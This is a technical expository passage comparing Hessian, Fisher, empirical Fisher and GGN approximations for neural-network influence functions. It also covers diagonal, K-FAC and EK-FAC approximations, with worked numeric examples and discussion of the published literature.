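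Martens proved the result for exponential families in general. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) credit earlier papers with the squared-error and cross-entropy cases. They also note that statisticians already knew the connection from the Fisher scoring method.

The Fisher may not equal the GGN when the network's outputs are not natural parameters. Martens gives the example of a network that outputs the mean and log-variance of a Gaussian. The second derivatives of the loss then depend on y, and Λ has a negative eigenvalue whenever y differs from the predicted mean. The usual GGN is undefined in this case because it requires a loss that is convex in the outputs. The Fisher still exists and has no negative eigenvalues.

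### The final layer

For the final layer alone, the parameters are the weights W and the logits are s = Wf, with f frozen. Every second derivative of s with respect to W is zero, so Q = 0 and

H = G = F.

This holds for any W, even if training has not converged or the model predicts poorly. For logistic regression with one weight vector, all three matrices are the average of p(1 − p)ffᵀ. The formula requires no second derivatives of a network, so using the Fisher at this layer neither adds error nor saves computation.

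An L2 penalty is part of the training loss but not of the likelihood, so the Fisher omits the penalty's curvature. That curvature must be added to the Fisher for the result to equal the Hessian of the training loss.

### Whole networks

The residual term multiplies output errors e by the outputs' second derivatives, so it is small when either factor is small. Kunstner and colleagues bound it for networks in which no output has curvature above β in any direction. For an average loss, their bound becomes

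‖H − G‖ ≤ β (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ |eᵢₖ|,

where the norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue. (Their proposition squares the norm on the left, but their proof bounds the norm itself.) For cross-entropy, the inner sum is twice the probability that the model gives to wrong classes. If the correct class gets 0.99 on average, the bound is 0.02β.

A near-perfect fit is weaker evidence that the GGN is close to the Hessian in classification than in regression. With squared error, Λ stays at 1 as the errors shrink, so the GGN dominates the Hessian. With cross-entropy, Λ shrinks too. In a two-class model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the error is 0.01 and Λ is 0.0099. Both approach zero at the same rate, so the residual term may not shrink relative to the GGN.

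The relative size matters because influence uses the inverse. Since

H⁻¹ − G⁻¹ = −H⁻¹QG⁻¹,

a small Q can cause a large error where the curvature is low. If G has a curvature of 0.001 in some direction and Q adds another 0.001, the GGN doubles the inverse there. Damping limits this effect. With λ = 0.1, the same change in curvature alters the inverse by about 1%.

The second factor is small in very wide networks. Hong and colleagues describe the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its outputs stay close to linear in the parameters throughout training. The residual term is then negligible even if the fit is poor, but this depends on the initialisation and a small learning rate.

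In ReLU networks, the residual term is zero within each layer's block wherever the Hessian exists. With the other layers fixed, the network's output is piecewise linear in one layer's weights, so its second derivatives with respect to those weights are zero wherever they exist. Second derivatives that mix two layers can be non-zero, as with w₁ and w₂ above. This two-weight example contradicts Martens's statement that the Hessian and the GGN coincide for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists.

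In a ReLU network, the Fisher information matrix and the Hessian can differ only in the blocks for curvature between layers. Without those blocks, replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix changes nothing. The replacement also leaves the diagonal approximation unchanged, since every diagonal entry lies within a layer's block. With smooth activations such as tanh, it can introduce an error within the layers' blocks too.

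Hong and colleagues caution that the residual term may contain curvature that influence functions need. Researchers in optimisation usually discard the term because training works better without it, but that doesn't show that the resulting influence scores are accurate. Retraining experiments on small networks, covered later, directly measure how much accuracy is lost by discarding it.

### Why a matrix without negative eigenvalues helps

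A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian can reverse the sign of an example's contribution to an influence score, and damping can inflate that contribution. Adding a damping constant of 0.01 to an eigenvalue of −0.0099 gives 0.0001, so the inverse multiplies the gradient's component along that eigenvector by 10,000. The Fisher has no negative eigenvalues, so with the same damping its inverse never multiplies any component by more than 100.

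Martens suggests two further advantages of the GGN for optimisation. First, positive and negative contributions from different examples cannot cancel, so a small sample of the data gives a more reliable estimate of the GGN than of the Hessian. This should also help influence methods that use small random batches, such as LiSSA. Second, the GGN omits the residual term, which may be unreliable except very close to the current parameters, because the signs of its contributions can change often as the parameters move.

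Neither argument shows that the Fisher is a more accurate second derivative than the Hessian at the trained parameters. When the assumptions behind the influence function hold, its derivation requires the Hessian. The Fisher is easier to justify when training stopped early and those assumptions fail.

### The empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher uses the training labels where the Fisher uses labels drawn from the model:

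F̃ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ) ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ)ᵀ.

Kunstner and colleagues report that many machine-learning papers call F̃ "the Fisher", while some statisticians call F the "empirical Fisher" because it averages over observed inputs. Programmers have also used F̃ when reimplementing methods designed for F. A reader can tell which matrix a method uses by checking where its labels come from.

In logistic regression, the empirical Fisher depends on the observed labels, but the Hessian does not. Let f be an example's feature vector, p the predicted probability of class 1, and y the label, either 1 or 0. The gradient of the loss is (p − y)f, so the empirical Fisher weights each ffᵀ by (y − p)², whereas the Hessian weights it by p(1 − p).

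| Training example, with p = 0.99 | Weight in the Hessian and Fisher | Weight in the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, y = 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Wrong label, y = 0 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

At p = 0.99, the empirical weight is 99 times smaller than the Hessian's weight if the label is 1, and 99 times larger if the label is 0. These errors cancel on average if the model's probabilities are right. For example, if 99 of 100 examples with p = 0.99 have the label 1 and one has the label 0, the average empirical weight is (99 × 0.0001 + 0.9801)/100 = 0.0099, the same as in the Hessian. The errors don't cancel when the example labelled 0 has unusual features, or when the model has fitted every label.

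These weights can reverse an influence ranking. Suppose a training example's features have length 1 and are orthogonal to those of every other training example, and the test gradient has a component of 1 along them. Without damping or a penalty, the curvature in that direction is the example's weight divided by n, so its influence score has size n|p − y| divided by the weight. With the Hessian, the score is 100n if the label is wrong and about 1.01n if it is correct. With the empirical Fisher, these two scores are swapped. Real examples share directions, which weakens the effect, but a mislabeled outlier comes close to this case.

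A related problem arises when a network has many more parameters than its n training examples. At an unpenalised minimum, the training gradients sum to zero. If they have no other linear dependence, then as the damping shrinks to zero, every example's influence on its own loss under the empirical Fisher approaches n − 1, and its influence on any other training example's loss approaches −1. In that limit, the scores don't show which training examples matter most to one another, so any variation within either group of scores depends on the damping.

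### The argument over the empirical version

Kunstner and colleagues examine two common justifications for the empirical Fisher. The first is that it is itself a GGN, if one treats the probability of the training label as the network's output and −log as the loss. They agree that this fits the formal definition, but point out that the slope of −log b is −1/b, which is never zero for a probability. This slope multiplies the part of the Hessian that this GGN omits, so that part need not vanish, however well the model fits. In least squares, the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared error, so it vanishes as the errors approach zero, while the Fisher approaches the Hessian.

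The second justification is that the two matrices agree near a minimum when the model fits the data well. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this requires a model able to represent the true distribution of labels, and enough data to find it. In their logistic regression tests on artificial data, models that violated this condition had a misleading empirical Fisher even at the minimum, although they were more accurate (at least 85%) than models that met it (73%). A large network may be flexible enough to represent the true distribution, but it can also fit the training labels almost perfectly, which makes the individual gradients and the empirical Fisher nearly zero.

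They also used the Fisher and the empirical Fisher to rescale gradients during training. On a housing-price regression, the empirical Fisher sometimes gave a step nearly opposite to the Fisher's, but it worked well on the a1a classification dataset. These tests are less directly relevant to influence functions, which are computed after training, but they show that the two matrices can produce steps that differ in direction as well as scale.

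The case for the empirical Fisher is mainly practical. Martens recommends the true Fisher wherever possible, but he lists the advantages of the empirical Fisher: it is simple to implement, its rank is at most the number of training examples, and its diagonal is easy to compute. He also observes that its wrong overall scale does little harm in methods that correct for scale. Overall scale does not affect influence rankings either, but errors in the relative weights of different examples can.

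Kunstner and colleagues offer a possible reason for the empirical Fisher's success in optimisation. Training usually follows noisy gradients from small batches, and the empirical Fisher measures how much gradients vary between examples. Dividing by it shortens steps in noisy directions. This explanation does not apply to influence functions, which estimate where a minimum moves and involve no noisy steps. DataInf and TrackStar, two attribution methods for language models, nevertheless use the empirical Fisher, building their curvature matrices from gradients at observed labels.

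### Sampling labels from the model

Estimating the true Fisher need not take more work than computing the empirical one. For each training input, we draw one label from the model's predicted distribution, compute the gradient of the loss as if that label were correct, and take the gradient's outer product with itself. The expectation of this product is the example's contribution to the Fisher, so the average over the training set is an unbiased estimate. For a language model, the label is a sampled next token, while the preceding text still comes from the training data.

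The estimate can be noisy for confident models. At p = 0.99, a sampled label gives a weight of 0.0001 with probability 0.99 and 0.9801 with probability 0.01. The mean is the correct value, 0.0099, but the standard deviation is about ten times as large. Averaging over many inputs reduces the noise.

Using the most likely label instead of a random one removes the noise but introduces a bias. In the logistic example, the most likely label always gives 0.0001. With squared error, the most likely label is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero, and therefore the matrix is too.

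Sampling labels is also optional, because computing J once for each input and inserting the known formula for Λ gives the exact Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues recommend this over drawing many labels per input, because each new draw repeats the compute-intensive part of the calculation. At the final layer, J consists only of the features, so there is no reason to sample.

### Fisher kernels

Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) used Fisher information matrices to find influential training examples in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*. A Fisher kernel measures the similarity of two examples by multiplying the log-likelihood gradient of one by the inverse Fisher matrix and then by the gradient of the other. This is the influence score with F in place of H. They combined the kernel with a greedy algorithm that selects training examples to represent a set of test examples,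 favouring sets with little redundancy.

They also argue that, for a negative log-likelihood loss, gradient products at the training labels equal the Hessian, so second derivatives need not be computed. These products form the empirical Fisher, which the logistic example above shows does not equal the Hessian in general. The error in the proof occurs when it differentiates the condition ∇R(θ̂) = 0 with respect to θ. The gradient is zero only at the minimum, so its derivative there need not be zero. That derivative is the Hessian, which would have no inverse if it were zero.

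The flaw does not invalidate their experiments. On handwritten digits, they selected the training images most responsible for misclassified 4s and 9s. Removing up to 200 of these images improved test accuracy, whereas removing random images generally lowered it. On a spam dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, their method found more of the flipped labels than ranking each example by its influence on its own loss. The two methods also differed in how they selected examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the matrix.

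### RelatIF

The same few outliers and mislabeled examples often have the highest influence on many unrelated predictions. To address this, *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) proposes two versions of a correction that divides the influence score by a measure of the training example's effect on the whole model.

- The first limits how far the parameters may move, which leads to division by ‖H⁻¹g_train‖. It uses the Hessian.
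- The second limits the expected squared change in the loss, over labels drawn from the model. If the example's weight changes by ε, that expectation is ε² g_trainᵀF⁻¹FF⁻¹g_train = ε² g_trainᵀF⁻¹g_train, so the score is divided by the square root of g_trainᵀF⁻¹g_train. It uses the true Fisher, and the cancellation works only because the labels come from the model.

In the orthogonal example above, the second version gives the wrong-label and correct-label examples equal scores. The Hessian makes the wrong-label example 99 times as influential as the correct-label one, whereas the empirical Fisher makes the correct-label example more influential. By suppressing outliers, an empirical Fisher may therefore produce explanations that look more sensible to a user but predict the effect of removing an example less accurately.

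Barshan and colleagues used ordinary influence and RelatIF to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Ordinary influence selected only 4,869 distinct images, and the model assigned their labels an average probability of 0.511. RelatIF selected about 26,430, with an average probability of 0.928. RelatIF's examples are therefore more varied and more typical, but by design it does not rank them by the effect of removing them.

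Barshan and colleagues justify using either matrix by arguing that the Fisher and the Hessian approximately agree if the labels follow the model's predicted distribution. They also report that the two returned similar examples in practice. The stronger result for linear layers applies to their logistic regression on handwritten digits, so the two matrices are equal whatever the distribution of the labels, apart from any penalty.

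### Error bounds for Fisher-based influence

Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, analyse the error from using the true Fisher to predict the parameters after retraining. They average over the training inputs and take the expectation over labels drawn from the model, so their matrix is F, not F̃. Their bound assumes strongly convex losses and has three terms. Two have a factor of 1/n² and resemble terms in bounds for the Hessian. The third comes from substituting the Fisher for the Hessian and has a factor of only 1/n. It is proportional to the model's output errors on the training set and to how quickly the outputs' gradients change with the parameters.

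The third term vanishes if the outputs are linear in the parameters or if the model fits the data perfectly, which agrees with the results above. Otherwise it can matter even with a lot of data. Removing one example typically changes the parameters by an amount of order 1/n, and the error from this term has the same 1/n factor, so it does not become negligible relative to that change as n grows unless the fit also improves.

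Lev and Wilson estimate that multiplying a vector by the Fisher matrix takes about three-quarters of the computation needed to multiply it by the Hessian. On images of planes and cars, the Fisher calculation took 638 seconds for a ResNet-18 network, compared with 1,501 seconds for the Hessian. For a smaller network, the times were 283 and 311 seconds. The most influential training images were the same with both matrices, and the scores differed by less than 20% of the largest influence. This agreement does not show that either estimate predicts the effect of retraining.

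In another experiment, Lev and Wilson trained a network with one very wide hidden layer and almost no regularization, then used influence to approximate five-fold cross-validation without retraining. The Fisher-based estimate followed the test loss as training continued, while the Hessian-based estimate was unstable and gave invalid values. They designed the setting to be difficult for the Hessian, which they expected to be close to singular. The result is evidence that the Fisher is more stable to invert, but it does not show that the residual term is unimportant in a properly damped calculation.

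*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the damped GGN as standard practice in influence-function analysis. The paper uses it for classification, regression and next-token prediction, where it equals the damped Fisher. Inverting it for large networks still requires further approximations.

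## When the off-diagonal entries can be dropped

Under the diagonal approximation, the influence score becomes a sum with one term per parameter:

score ≈ Σⱼ g_test,ⱼ g_train,ⱼ / Hⱼⱼ.

For the language-model output layer with 524 million weights, the diagonal takes up 2.1 gigabytes, compared with 1.1 exabytes for the full Hessian. But the diagonal approximation computes each term as if removing a training example changed only that term's parameter. This ignores how the best value of one parameter depends on the others, which the off-diagonal entries measure.

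### The final layer's entries

The final layer's Hessian is the average of (diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ ffᵀ over the training examples. Its diagonal entry for the weight that connects feature j to class c is therefore

(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ_c(1 − pᵢ_c) fᵢⱼ².

A diagonal entry is small when its feature is usually near zero or its class's probability is almost always near 0 or 1. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write out the off-diagonal entries class by class in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*. Two weights of the same class c, for features j and l, have the entry (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ_c(1 − pᵢ_c) fᵢⱼfᵢₗ, which is non-zero when the features are correlated. Two weights of different classes c and k have the entry −(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ_c pᵢₖ fᵢⱼfᵢₗ, which arises because raising one class's probability lowers the others.

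Competition can spoil the diagonal approximation even with a single feature. Suppose that feature is a constant 1, so the model can only learn how common each class is, and that 90% of the training examples belong to class 1, 5% to class 2 and 5% to class 3. Take a training example from class 2 and a test example from class 3. Their gradients are (0.9, −0.95, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.05, −0.95). The exact score is −1: without the class 2 example, class 3 is slightly more common in the training data, so the test loss falls. (The Hessian has a flat direction here, but neither gradient has a component along it, so the score is still well defined.) The diagonal gives

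0.81/0.09 − 0.0475/0.0475 − 0.0475/0.0475 = 7,

which marks the example as helpful. Both gradients push the class 1 weight the same way, and the diagonal counts that as strong agreement because it ignores how the other two weights respond.

If the K classes are equally common, keeping only the diagonal multiplies every influence score by K/(K − 1), which doesn't change the ranking. Dropping the off-diagonal entries between classes therefore distorts the ranking most when one class has most of the probability.

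### Two correlated parameters

The effect of correlated features is easiest to see with two parameters and the Hessian

H = [1 0.9; 0.9 1], with inverse H⁻¹ ≈ [5.26 −4.74; −4.74 5.26].

The eigenvalues of H are 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1), so the loss rises steeply when both parameters move together and hardly at all when they move in opposite directions. The diagonal approximation replaces H with the identity matrix.

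| Test gradient | Training gradient | Exact score | Diagonal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.05 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 20 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −4.74 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | −4.21 | 1 |

The diagonal score is nearly twice the exact score in the first row and a tenth of it in the second, so no single correction factor fixes both. The diagonal approximation can also rank pairs in the wrong order. If the gradients in the first row were (1.2, 1.2), the exact score would be 1.52 and the diagonal score 2.88, so the diagonal approximation would wrongly rank that pair above the second.

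In the third row, the diagonal approximation gives zero influence because the two gradients involve different parameters. But removing that training example moves the parameters by an amount proportional to H⁻¹(0, 1) = (−4.74, 5.26). The second parameter rises, and the first falls almost as far to compensate. In the last row, a harmful example gets a positive score, which is the worst outcome for someone cleaning a dataset.

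### A bound on the error

How far the diagonal can go wrong depends on the size of the off-diagonal part relative to the diagonal. Let D be the diagonal part of H, including any damping, and divide each entry Hᵢⱼ by √(HᵢᵢHⱼⱼ). The result is I + E, where E has zeros on its diagonal and correlations everywhere else. Let ρ be the norm of E, its largest absolute eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, the series

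(I + E)⁻¹ = I − E + E² − E³ + …

converges, and the diagonal approximation keeps only its first term. The error in the rescaled inverse is at most

ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + … = ρ/(1 − ρ).

The bound is 0.11 when ρ = 0.1 and 9 when ρ = 0.9. The two-parameter example reaches the bound of 9 exactly, because along (1, −1) the true inverse is 10 and the inverse of the diagonal approximation is 1.

The diagonal score is the dot product of the two gradients after each entry is divided by √Hⱼⱼ. The bound limits its error to ρ/(1 − ρ) times the product of the rescaled gradients' lengths, so its sign must be correct if the absolute cosine of the angle between the rescaled gradients exceeds ρ/(1 − ρ). Unrelated gradients in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the bound guarantees the sign for such pairs only if ρ is below about 0.02. The diagonal approximation is therefore safer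 for pairs of examples with very similar gradients than for the many weakly related pairs in a large dataset.

Small correlations can add up to a large ρ. If every pair of 2,048 features has a correlation of 0.01, the rescaled matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 + 2,047 × 0.01 ≈ 21.5 in the direction the features share. Dropping these correlations makes influence in that direction about 21.5 times too large.

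Linear regression also explains the accumulation. The Fisher information matrix is the covariance matrix of the gradient when the labels come from the model. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, use a standard result on inverse covariance matrices. Entry j on the diagonal of the inverse is one over the variance that remains after predicting gradient entry j linearly from all the others. If the others explain a share R² of the variance, the true inverse entry is 1/(Hⱼⱼ(1 − R²)), whereas the diagonal approximation gives 1/Hⱼⱼ. In the two-parameter example, R² = 0.81, so the inverse entry is 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26. With thousands of features, R² can be close to 1 even if every pairwise correlation is modest.

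### Centred and decorrelated features

For a final layer trained with squared error, the Hessian entries linking weights of different outputs are zero. For weights of the same output, the entry for features j and l is the average of fⱼfₗ, which equals the features' covariance plus the product of their means. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the Hessian is diagonal and the approximation is exact.

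With cross-entropy, it is not enough for the features to be centred and uncorrelated. Take logistic regression on two features that are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, so that they meet both conditions. Suppose both have a trained weight of 2. When the features agree, the logit is 4 or −4 and the curvature weight p(1 − p) is 0.018. When they disagree, the logit is 0 and the curvature weight is 0.25. Almost all the curvature therefore comes from examples where the features disagree, and the Hessian's off-diagonal entry is −0.87 times its diagonal entries. The features have to be centred and uncorrelated after weighting each example by p(1 − p), and those curvature weights change as the model trains. With several classes, there are also off-diagonal entries between the weights of different classes, because raising one class's probability lowers the others'.

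Features from a ReLU layer are never negative, so they usually fail even the simpler condition. The product fⱼfₗ is positive whenever both features are active, and no negative products cancel it in the average. Suppose two features are the positive parts of independent standard Gaussian variables. Each has mean 0.40 and mean square 0.5, so the average product is 0.16 and the rescaled off-diagonal entry is 0.32, even though the features are independent. With 2,048 such features, ρ is about 650.

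If the features are non-negative, influence scores computed with the diagonal can never identify a training example as harmful to a test example with the same label, however strong the damping. When two examples share a label, their output errors p − y have the same sign in every class, negative or zero for the correct class and positive or zero for the others, so every term of the score is zero or positive. Koh and Liang's gradient products without H⁻¹ have the same defect, and the diagonal only divides each of their terms by a positive number. The scores therefore can't flag a zebra labelled "antelope" as harmful to the model's predictions for antelopes, though a user checking those predictions would want to find it.

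Centring the features, by subtracting each one's mean, removes the part of the off-diagonal entries that comes from the product of the means but leaves the part that comes from the covariances. If the layer has a bias, adjusting it keeps the model's predictions the same. Martens and Grosse discuss an earlier argument by Raiko and colleagues that centring brings a network's Fisher closer to diagonal, but they object that the argument assumes the activities of different units within a layer are uncorrelated.

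### Damping and diagonal dominance

Damping adds λ only to the diagonal entries, so ρ is at most the norm of the off-diagonal part divided by λ. Making λ eleven times that norm is enough to keep the rescaled error below 10%. In the two-parameter example, λ = 10 changes the exact scores in the first two rows of the table to 0.168 and 0.198, and the diagonal approximation gives 0.182 for both.

But the exact scores now differ by a factor of 1.18, down from 19. Damping this strong makes the diagonal accurate by making the curvature almost irrelevant, so both scores are close to the plain gradient product divided by λ. Martens and Sutskever, in *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, similarly warn that penalizing step size too strongly during training makes the steps reliable but uselessly small. For influence, agreement between a diagonal and a full inverse at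 high damping is weak evidence that they agree at the damping that best predicts retraining.

A matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. If that sum is never more than a fraction q of the diagonal entry, then ρ is at most q, so dominance guarantees that the bound applies. This condition is very strict for a large layer. With 2,048 features on the same scale, the average absolute correlation would have to be below 0.0005. Even independent centred features fail this condition in a sample of 50,000 examples, because their chance correlations average about 0.0036 in absolute value and sum to 7.3 across a row. The bound still applies to them, because the random errors mostly cancel and ρ is only about 0.45.

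An undamped softmax layer with a weight vector for every class can't satisfy either condition. Its Hessian has at least d flat directions, so it has no inverse, while every strictly diagonally dominant matrix does. Those directions also give E an eigenvalue of −1, so ρ is at least 1. The bound can apply only with a penalty, some damping, or one class's weights fixed at zero.

### The choice of coordinates

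The exact influence score does not change under an invertible linear change of parameters. If θ = Tφ for an invertible matrix T, then in the coordinates φ the gradients become Tᵀg and the Hessian becomes TᵀHT, and the T's cancel in the score. The diagonal score also stays the same if T only rescales each parameter, but it generally changes if T mixes them.

The Hessian in the two-parameter example becomes diagonal if we rotate the parameter axes by 45 degrees, which leaves the model and data unchanged. With (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 and (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2 as the parameters, the Hessian is diag(1.9, 0.1). The diagonal approximation is now exact, giving 1.05, 20 and −4.74.

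Every symmetric matrix has axes like these, given by its eigenvectors. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) describes multiplication by a full inverse as three steps: rotate the gradient into the eigenvectors' coordinates, divide each entry by an eigenvalue, and rotate back. The entry-wise diagonal approximation skips the rotations. Finding the eigenvectors of the whole matrix takes as much computation as inverting it, so the practical task is to find good axes with less computation.

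### K-FAC for one layer

K-FAC finds such axes from the form of a layer's gradient. Let a be the layer's input, with a 1 appended for the bias, let s = Wa be its output before the activation function, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The derivative with respect to the weight that connects input j to output k is δₖaⱼ, so the layer's gradient is δ ⊗ a. The Fisher block for the layer is

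E[(δ ⊗ a)(δ ⊗ a)ᵀ] = E[δδᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ],

where the expectation covers training inputs and labels drawn from the model. So far this is exact. *K-FAC*'s approximation is to average the two factors separately:

E[δδᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ] ≈ B ⊗ A, with B = E[δδᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ].

The inverse of B ⊗ A is B⁻¹ ⊗ A⁻¹, so only the two small matrices need inverting. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights and a Fisher block with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, but A and B have 16.8 million entries each. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, explains the method by first showing how Kronecker products arise in curvature matrices. For two examples that each use the layer once, the score is a product of two smaller ones:

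(δ_testᵀ B⁻¹ δ_train)(a_testᵀ A⁻¹ a_train).

Unlike the entry-wise diagonal, the Kronecker-factored approximation accounts for correlations among the layer's inputs and among its output gradients. Martens and Grosse show that it amounts to assuming that products of inputs are independent of products of output gradients, and they doubt that any realistic assumptions make it exact in general. It is exact for a final layer trained with squared error, because E[δδᵀ] is then the identity matrix for every input.

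They also express the error through cumulants, which measure interactions among three or four variables that means and covariances don't capture. These cumulants are zero when the variables are jointly Gaussian. In a digit classifier with tanh units, the total absolute error over the middle four layers was 2,894, and the upper bound computed from the cumulants was 4,135. The closeness of the two figures suggests that non-Gaussian interactions account for most of the error in that network, though it had only 20 units in each hidden layer.

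K-FAC is also much less sensitive to the choice of coordinates. Martens and Grosse prove that, without damping, its training steps are the same after any invertible linear change to a layer's inputs, including shifts such as centring. The same is true of influence scores, so centring the features does not affect scores from undamped K-FAC, although it can change every score from an entry-wise diagonal.

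### EK-FAC as a diagonal in better coordinates

Let the columns of U_A and U_B be the eigenvectors of A and B. The eigenvectors of B ⊗ A are the columns of U = U_B ⊗ U_A, and each of its eigenvalues is the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of B. K-FAC is therefore diagonal in the basis U, but its diagonal entries need not match the actual curvature along those axes.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. For 60% of examples, the input is a = (1, 0) and the mean of δ² is 0.25. For the other 40%, a = (0, 1) and the mean of δ² is 0.01. The true Fisher block is diag(0.15, 0.004). K-FAC multiplies A = diag(0.6, 0.4) by B = 0.154, which gives diag(0.092, 0.062). Its curvature for the second input is about 15 times too large, so influence in that direction is about 15 times too small. An entry-wise diagonal would be exact here, so K-FAC isn't always the better approximation.

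EK-FAC keeps the axes and corrects the entries. Along the axis formed by column k of U_B and column j of U_A, it uses

s_kj = E[(u_kᵀδ)² (v_jᵀa)²],

the mean squared gradient along that axis. In the example this recovers 0.15 and 0.004. George and colleagues prove that no other diagonal in these coordinates is closer to the true block G in Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotation leaves this norm unchanged, so

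‖G − USUᵀ‖² = ‖UᵀGU − S‖².

A diagonal S affects only the diagonal entries of UᵀGU − S, which are all zero when S has the same diagonal as UᵀGU. The diagonal entries of UᵀGU are the s_kj. K-FAC also uses a diagonal matrix in these coordinates, so EK-FAC is always at least as close to G as K-FAC is.

This does not guarantee that its inverse is closer, as George and colleagues point out, and influence is calculated with the inverse. In the two-parameter example, the identity is the closest diagonal matrix to H, by the same proof, at a distance of 1.27. The matrix 0.19I is further from H, at 1.71, but its inverse is closer to H⁻¹, at 6.7 compared with 9.0 for the identity.

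The case for EK-FAC therefore depends on its choice of axes. George and colleagues compared gradient correlations for 250 parameters in one layer of a small digit network, and found them far weaker along the Kronecker axes than along the original ones. This supports using a diagonal approximation along the Kronecker axes, though it discards any correlation that remains. Hong and colleagues note that correcting the eigenvalues cannot help when the true axes are not of Kronecker form. The correction improved influence scores in most of their tests, but Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit in language models.

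### Nearly block-diagonal Hessians

K-FAC and EK-FAC as described above treat each layer separately, which assumes curvature between layers can be dropped. The GGN block between two layers is the average of J₁ᵀΛJ₂, where J₁ and J₂ contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to each layer's parameters. This block is small if the two layers change the outputs in unrelated ways.

Martens and Grosse found that this assumption holds better for the inverse of the Fisher than for the Fisher itself. In their digit network, the Fisher had large entries between layers, but its inverse was concentrated in the blocks for single layers and neighbouring layers. They explain this with the regression result above. The best predictors of a gradient are usually the other gradients in its layer, so gradients from distant layers add little once those are known. Large off-diagonal blocks in a Hessian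 therefore do not rule out a nearly block-diagonal inverse.

Studies of the Hessian itself have found finer blocks, one for each neuron or class. Dong and colleagues trace the observation to Ronan Collobert's 2004 thesis, which reported a nearly block-diagonal Hessian for a network with one hidden layer, trained on two classes with cross-entropy. The pattern disappeared with squared error. Collobert argued that the off-diagonal blocks, which link different neurons, are small because they contain the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks as the model becomes confident. Dong and colleagues reply that the diagonal blocks contain the same factor, so it cannot explain why the off-diagonal blocks are smaller. They also found the block structure before training began.

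They argue that the number of classes matters more. In a randomly initialised classifier with C classes, every probability is about 1/C. The weight is therefore about 1/C² for a block between two classes and about (1/C)(1 − 1/C) for a block within one class. The ratio of the first to the second is 1/(C − 1), or 0.11 for ten classes and 0.000008 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. They prove that the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/C for the output layer and to 1/√C for the blocks between hidden neurons. The proof assumes Gaussian data, random weights, and a number of examples that grows in proportion to the number of input features. In their experiments on artificial data, the blocks within each layer persisted throughout training, and an initial pattern of entries between the layers faded under cross-entropy. They present a large number of classes as a sufficient cause, but not the only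 one.

The ratio compares single blocks, but each class has C − 1 blocks linking it to the others. For any one feature, the entries that link a class to all the others add up to exactly the size of the diagonal entry, whatever C is. Dropping these entries does little harm when the probabilities are equal, as with the equally common classes above, but trained models can be far from that case. Suppose the constant-feature example had 1,000 classes, with one at 90% and the rest sharing the remainder equally. For two examples from different rare classes, the exact score would still be −1, and dropping the entries between classes would still give about 7.

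Even if those blocks are negligible, the remaining matrix is not diagonal. The block for class c is the average of p_c(1 − p_c)ffᵀ. With 2,048 features, it has 4.2 million entries, of which 2,048 are on the diagonal. Adding classes shrinks all of these entries together, so the correlations between features don't change. For example, in the network that Dong and colleagues use in their proof, the output layer receives ReLU features of nearly independent Gaussian variables. The rescaled off-diagonal entries within every block are about 0.32, however many classes there are.

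Transformers, the networks behind language models, have a similar structure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Adam-mini*, 2024) computed the Hessian blocks of a small transformer after one training step. They found dense blocks for each attention head in the query and key weights and for each output neuron in the feed-forward weights. The pattern in the value weights was less clear. For the embedding and output layers, they treat each token as a block.

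Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a diagonal works inside a dense block. They used Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients and so rescales by a diagonal matrix. They generated random matrices with fixed eigenvalues and rotated the eigenvectors to vary how close the matrices were to diagonal. Adam's rescaling evened out the curvature when the matrix was close to diagonal and did much less when it was dense. On a dense block from a test problem, gradient descent with one well-chosen step size beat Adam. This evidence is indirect because Adam's scaling isn't the Hessian's diagonal, but keeping the eigenvalues fixed isolates the effect of rotating the eigenvectors.

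A diagonal that works well in an optimiser may still be too inaccurate for an influence function. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, reports that the Hessian moves towards block-diagonal form during training, and proves that this structure makes Adam's diagonal scaling effective. The explanation depends on differences between blocks, which *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) links to Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent. If one block has much higher curvature than another, a diagonal can give each a suitable step size. This helps an optimiser even if the scaling within a block is crude, because later steps can correct the error. An influence function applies the inverse only once, so an error within a block directly affects the score. Martens and Grosse describe the curvature of neural networks as "highly non-diagonal". They estimate that methods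 using it more fully need about a hundred updates where diagonal ones need 10,000 to 100,000.

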